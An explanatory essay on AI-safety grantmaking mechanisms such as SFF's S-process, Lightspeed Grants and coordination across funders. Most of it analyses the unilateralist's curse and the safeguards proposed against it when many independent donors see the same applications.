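A donor who gives $1,000 at a matching rate of 1 doesn't necessarily cause $2,000 of extra giving. If the organisation was going to raise enough anyway, it would have received the whole pledge without that donor. Otherwise, the donor brings in another $1,000 from Tallinn, but he might have given that money to a different project. In that case, the donor influences where Tallinn gives more than the amount he gives. Every deadline in the 2025 list had passed by 30 September 2026, so donors now have to look for new pledges. SFF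 is continuing the programme in its 2026 round.

SFF also publishes lists of where more money would go. For the 2025 lists, it reran the algorithm with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would get $220,000 more in the first case and $1.21 million more in the second. The non-profit SecureBio would get $780,000 more and $950,000 more, so most of the extra money the recommenders wanted for it comes within the first $5 million.

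This is useful to a donor who wants to know what the next dollar would buy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) includes only recommendations of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what an organisation requested, so it omits some very small funding gaps. The larger list is also less certain because Tallinn's functions for trusting each recommender covered only the first $5 million, and SFF had to extrapolate for the other $10 million.

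The amounts date from 2025, and other donors may have filled some of the gaps since, so anyone using the lists should ask an organisation what it has raised before giving. But the lists let someone with $1,000 and a spare evening use the results of months of work by twelve evaluators for free, while still deciding where the money goes.

### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 to do something similar much faster. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had helped design SFF's speculation grants and had worked on grants for the LTFF.

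Lightspeed's application was meant to take one to two hours. Lightspeed accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million, and it could arrange for a charity to receive the money on behalf of individuals. About five evaluators would distribute $5 million and answer applicants by around the start of August. Applicants in a hurry could ask for a response within 14 days, in which case SFF's speculators could fund them immediately.

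Lightspeed's calculation differed a little from taking turns. The funders first gave each evaluator a budget, and the software worked out how each would spend it alone. When several evaluators had funded the same dollar of a project, they split the cost and got the rest back to spend on their next choices. The software repeated this until there was almost nothing left to refund.

Suppose A and B both want a project to get $40,000, but it is A's first choice and B's second. If they take turns, A may have paid for most of it before B contributes. Under Lightspeed's method, each pays $20,000, and A can spend the other $20,000 on something else. This is fairer to evaluators whose favourite projects are popular. It wouldn't change the earlier example, because A and B chose completely different projects there, so X would still get its $100,000.

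Funders could see the evaluations before deciding how much to give, and could still withdraw completely. Lightspeed hoped this would attract people who didn't want to hand their money to a fund like the LTFF but had no time to find projects themselves. The Network suited such donors less well, because they had to evaluate the projects on their own.

The final recommendations totaled $9.62 million, nearly twice the original budget. More money had arrived during the process, so Lightspeed reversed some rejections. The grants ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, and many went to individual researchers.

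Lightspeed was fast, though not quite as fast as it had advertised. Habryka remembers telling everyone within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant. But on 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, Lightspeed emailed over 200 people who had chosen the fast option to say that the time for such grants was over. It now expected to send final decisions on 14 August, less than six weeks after the deadline, compared with six to eight months for an SFF round.

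### Avoiding double funding in 2023

Lightspeed and SFF were running rounds at the same time, with different evaluators but many of the same applicants, so each could have given an organisation the full amount it needed. To prevent this, Lightspeed settled its grants first and SFF took them into account when deciding its own. If SFF's recommenders thought a project should have $500,000 and Lightspeed had already recommended $300,000, SFF would add $200,000.

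Lightspeed recommended $401,627 for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, and SFF recommended another $164,000. For FAR AI, Lightspeed recommended $472,577 and SFF $404,000. SFF's recommendations for the round totaled $9.16 million.

This arrangement was easy to make because Tallinn was the largest funder of both rounds and the two teams knew each other. On the Network, nobody set one donor's grants before the next donor decided.

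### Why Lightspeed stopped

Lightspeed has not run a second round, and Habryka gives a lack of money to run it as one of the main reasons. In the first round, five evaluators received $20,000 each, and the work took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's. Habryka thought continuing would need about $500,000 a year. If grants totalled about $10 million a year, that would be 5% of the amount granted, the same share Manifund asks its donors to add.

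That cost is low for grantmaking, but someone has to pay it. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which made it awkward for Lightcone to hand out millions of dollars.

Lightcone has since returned to the idea with Lightcone Commons, which builds on its work with the S-process. Funders can rely on evaluators, split the cost of a project, and join or leave without promising money in advance. Lightcone Commons has completed its first round of grants.

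## Whether sharing applications with many independent donors improves allocation

In a 2023 Facebook post announcing the Nonlinear Network, Kat Woods told rejected applicants to keep asking, because evaluations are noisy and an applicant needs only a handful of yeses. Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, replied that the same is true of applicants whose projects would do harm.

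### The 2023 debate

In Zabel's experience, a substantial fraction of rejected applications, though "very far from all" of them, looked harmful on balance rather than just poor value for money. For example, research presented as safety work might mainly make AI systems more capable, or a clumsy campaign might turn politicians against better campaigns later. If the people behind such a project keep applying, somebody will eventually fund it.

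Woods answered that big funders also miss risks and raise false alarms. Judging AI safety projects is like judging start-ups but harder, because investors find out years later whether a company made money. People in the field disagree about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of its best-known researchers, have done more good than harm. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat one funder's refusal as final, but it doesn't justify letting the keenest of fifty donors decide, because the noisier the judgements are, the more likely it is that one of the fifty is badly wrong.

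Woods also pointed out that these donors were giving anyway and that the Network only offered them more choice. This reply has merit, because fifty donors who can afford two grants each will make at most a hundred grants however many applications they read, and a longer list lets them drop their weakest choices. But a harmful project that only two of them might otherwise have heard about now reaches all fifty.

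Caleb Parikh, then executive director of EA Funds, asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the past year. Parikh thought existing funders already supported projects so far down their rankings that much of what they rejected had little upside or was harmful in their view. Woods didn't name a project but said that people often get only part of the money they ask for. Funders may do this deliberately because, as one forum commenter noted, a project's risks can grow faster than its benefits as it gets bigger.

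Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds, gave a better answer: the funding bar had risen, so funders were refusing projects that were clearly worth the money and that they would have supported a year earlier. The LTFF soon had to put on hold even grants that had met its bar. Money was less scarce in 2026, but at least 58 applications that a reviewer had endorsed still got no funding in grantmaking.ai's first round.

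Other commenters distrusted the argument from harm. Larissa said that the people who most often warned about other people's projects had themselves done the most damage to the effective altruism movement. Kerry said that such warnings had centralised funding in Open Philanthropy and its allies, and thought this dangerous because Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI and had ties to Anthropic. *Akash's Shortform* later described people in the movement's core circles calling groups "unilateralist" and "untrustworthy" if they criticised AI companies or favoured public advocacy. There were often genuine doubts about these groups, but Akash thought people had amplified them.

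If the large funders share a blind spot about AI companies, their dislike of a project gives an independent donor less reason to reject it, though harmful projects may still be common.

Akash, who had collected the Facebook comments for the EA Forum, thought the argument about the funding bar left out people who never apply, because major funders would have supported many of the FTX regrantors' projects but the grantees would not have thought to ask. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, calculates in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that finding a $1 million project ten times as good as a funder's bar, and moving money there from a project at the bar, creates $9 million of value. Stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the bar saves $500,000. The Network's short form did attract people who had never applied for research funding, such as Gabe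 Mukobi, but donors who only read a database don't seek out people who haven't applied.

### The unilateralist's curse

Zabel called the danger the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models it with a group of people who all want to serve the common good and can each act alone. Each person estimates the action's true value with some random error, and acts if their estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, the action still goes ahead if even one person's error is large enough, and the largest error tends to grow with the size of the group. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In auctions, the same effect makes the winning bidder overpay.

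If n donors each wrongly approve a harmful project with probability p, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives a good project's chances if p is the probability that a donor rightly approves it. Suppose each donor approves a harmful project 5% of the time and a good one 30% of the time:

| Donors who read the application | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that someone funds the good project |
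| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 15 | 54% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% |

Five donors all reject the good project 17% of the time, but fifty almost never do. Both sides of the Facebook debate were therefore partly right. Going from one donor to five raises the good project's chance of funding by 53 percentage points and the harmful one's by 18, while going from five to fifty raises them by 17 and 70 points respectively.

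If the total benefit of the good projects in the pool equals the total harm of the bad ones, the best number of donors in this example is six. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the best number is fourteen. Thirty or fifty donors is too many in either case, provided that every donor reads every application and can fund any project they like.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour caution. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues caution, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that lone action may have helped only because past societies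 were too deferential for other reasons. The applicants Woods described, who give up after one refusal, are a sign that AI safety has some of that deference too.

### What decides the balance

A commenter from Manifund described two hypothetical sets of a hundred projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest have no effect, so funding all of them yields +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding all of them yields −1,000. The commenter's intuition was that, as with start-ups, the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. But a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can cause further harm by funding someone who mishandles dangerous information.

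Donors also spot larger harms more easily. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, there is about an even chance that at least one of four people goes ahead with an action worth −1, but only about a 6% chance that at least one of fifty goes ahead with an action worth −3. The unilateralist's curse therefore mostly leads to funding for mildly harmful projects, unless the worst projects are also the hardest to recognise, which could well be true of research that speeds up AI.

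There is little direct evidence on how common harm is. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymised projects that a central grantmaker, usually the LTFF, had rejected, many of which others later funded. One applicant had produced no results or explanation after an earlier grant, and another funder had serious concerns about the competence of a project lead in a sensitive field. But Linch chose the examples partly for their risks, and says that most rejected projects simply don't seem worth the money. In one case another grantmaker funded the project without making the same checks, and Linch is reasonably sure that none of the feared problems occurred. Searches found no study since 2024 that tracked the outcomes of rejected AI safety applications, or that measured how much funders disagree by giving several of them the same applications.

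Donors' errors are probably correlated, since many of them read the same forums and trust the same experts. Suppose half of the harmful projects fool no donors, and the other half each fool one donor in ten. The average donor still errs 5% of the time, but fifty donors fund about half of the harmful projects, instead of the 92% they would fund if their errors were independent. Correlation also limits how many good projects get funded. If two good projects in five look bad to everyone and each of the others appeals to half of the donors, no number of donors will fund more than 60% of the good projects.

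The number of donors who read an application also matters. If each of the fifty donors reads a random tenth of the applications, a harmful project has a 22% chance of getting money and a good one 78%, roughly as if five donors had read every application. The Network sorted applications by donors' interests, so the number of readers was probably well below the number of members. Nonlinear published neither figure for individual applications.

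Finally, a project may need money from more than one donor. If it needs three donors out of fifty, the harmful project's chance of being funded falls from 92% to 46%, while the good project is still almost always funded. With only five donors, the same requirement cuts the good project's chance from 83% to 16%. Needing several donors is therefore a useful safeguard in a large network, but it seriously hinders good projects in a small one.

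### Allowing for the curse alone

A donor can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by requiring a higher estimate before giving. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when projects' true values vary as much as people's errors in estimating them. Someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but two people should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and four should each require at least 1.

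*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why. A donor's decision only matters if nobody else funds the project, and in that case the others have probably seen something wrong with it. But if they were all holding back for this same reason, their refusals would reveal nothing. With fifteen donors who are each right 75% of the time, and equal stakes either way, the stable strategy for a donor with a favourable impression is to give about 15% of the time. A harmful project is then funded 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every donor with a favourable impression gave, while a good one goes unfunded 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in only about 2% of cases.

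Real donors don't choose at random, and they rarely know who else has considered a project. Linch notes that other funders may have missed an unfunded project, or may have rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons or reasons that don't matter to this donor. Stein-Perlman recommends asking the grantmakers and experts who might know.

### Waiting for each other and paying twice

Donors who agree that a project is good can still fail to fund it. Suppose any one of n donors could pay for it, and each values seeing it funded at b and the next best use of the money at c. If they can't talk and each pays with the same probability, game theory predicts that nobody pays with probability (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). When b is twice c, two donors leave the project unfunded a quarter of the time and both pay for it another quarter. With fifty donors, nobody pays 49% of the time.

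Real donors have behaved like this. For example, regrantors each hoped that someone else's budget would cover Timaeus. The S-process has a similar weakness. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build it, told Chen that evaluators may avoid ranking a project highly if they expect others to fund it. Habryka's safeguard is for the funder to act last and check for this. Stein-Perlman thinks it is uncooperative to always try to be the donor of last resort, but admits to not knowing how donors should share costs.

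Donors can also give too readily when they guess what other funders will do. Several told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they "could do it more quickly". In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

Donors can avoid much of this if applicants keep a public record of what they have raised, or if one funder settles its grants before the next decides, as Lightspeed and SFF did in 2023. According to Manifund, Lightcone Commons instead lets invited grantors pay a project immediately and reimburses them from the first money the next round allocates to that project, so nobody loses by going first. This doesn't help if the first grantor was wrong about the project.

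### Why donors keep bad news to themselves

Woods hoped that a discussion channel would reduce the unilateralist's curse, since a donor tempted to fund a bad project would see other donors' objections. But people with objections have little reason to post them, because they gain nothing and the applicant may resent them for it.

Funders' objections are also often personal. A funder may like the idea but distrust the applicant, or think the applicant would spoil it for whoever tries next. The more donors can read such a comment, the more likely it is to reach the applicant. Linch adds that funders hold private information they can't pass on, that criticising small applicants looks like "punching down", and that promising people might not apply if they expected funders to circulate criticism of them.

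Many grantmakers also don't know whether a project they rejected is harmful. One commenter in the Facebook debate explained that a grantmaker can stop evaluating a project as soon as even an optimistic estimate falls below the funding bar. The project could still be slightly good or quite bad, and finding out which, or writing up reasons that would persuade others, takes more work. A grantmaker may therefore be fairly sure that a quarter of all applications are harmful without being able to say which ones, and donors could easily mistake its silence in the channel for approval.

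### Proposed safeguards

The same commenter suggested that three randomly chosen evaluators screen each application before donors see it. If all three judged the project harmful, donors would not see the application, and a split vote could go to a second panel. If each evaluator recognises a harmful project 80% of the time, all three do so 51% of the time, which cuts the project's chance of funding by one of fifty donors from 92% to about 45%. If each evaluator mistakes a good project for a harmful one 10% of the time, the panel wrongly stops one good project in a thousand.

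Under these assumptions, deciding by two votes out of three would work better, stopping 90% of harmful projects and 3% of good ones. Giving every panellist a veto would stop 27% of the good ones, because the curse also applies when any one person can block a project. Woods doubted that more than half of a hundred informed people would often agree that a project was harmful. If Woods is right, a panel would stop few projects under either voting rule. A panel would also take a lot of work, since grantmaking.ai's 581 applications would have needed 1,743 reviews before any donor saw them.

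Anonymous ratings would be easier for donors, who wouldn't have to put their names to a criticism or write a justification. Each donor who read an application would mark it as beneficial or harmful, or decline to say, and the organisers would remove it once a majority of the whole group seemed likely to consider it harmful. But an over-optimistic donor may be among the first readers and fund the project before it is removed. If removal takes five ratings, there is a 23% chance that one of those five donors wants to fund the project, so the scheme needs a short waiting period before anyone pays.

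Another commenter wanted to replace the shared database with a query service. A trusted third party would keep a record of every rejection, and a donor considering a project could ask to speak to the funders who had turned it down. This would protect confidences better than a channel with fifty readers, and it wouldn't send every proposal to the donors most willing to take risks. But only cautious donors would ask. Linch found that other funders often don't think to check whether the LTFF has rejected a project. The service would work better if donors had to query it before each grant, though it would still need an operator that rival funders trust.

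In the discussion of *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the project's organisers acknowledged that poor reviews could help harmful projects get money and that public criticism could hurt people. They were considering using an AI system to review comments, or showing negative comments only to verified funders.

SFF has tried something close to a screening panel. In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's grant process, formed a panel of outside organisations. *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* describes how the company consults them when people disagree about whether a grant would do more good than harm. According to Manifund, nine organisations take part, including FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, and the company asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants as positive or negative, or to abstain. Their opinions are not binding. The company especially seeks organisations active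 in the same area as the grant, which gets it informed opinions but may also mean asking an applicant's competitors.

The 2026 round shows that central caution can delay or block grants. Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, about 25 of which had expected money. Habryka guessed that this delayed $3–10 million. Habryka was planning a rival process at the time, but the company's chief executive also admitted to delays and "confusion and uncertainty", and said that the company had not facilitated some grants the evaluators recommended.

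SFF published the main round's recommendations on 30 September 2026. Three days later it withdrew one because the grantee had made public statements that SFF had not known about. Six evaluators on the main track and a panel of outside organisations had not prevented the recommendation. SFF had also already paid the grantee a speculation grant, which needs only one person's approval.
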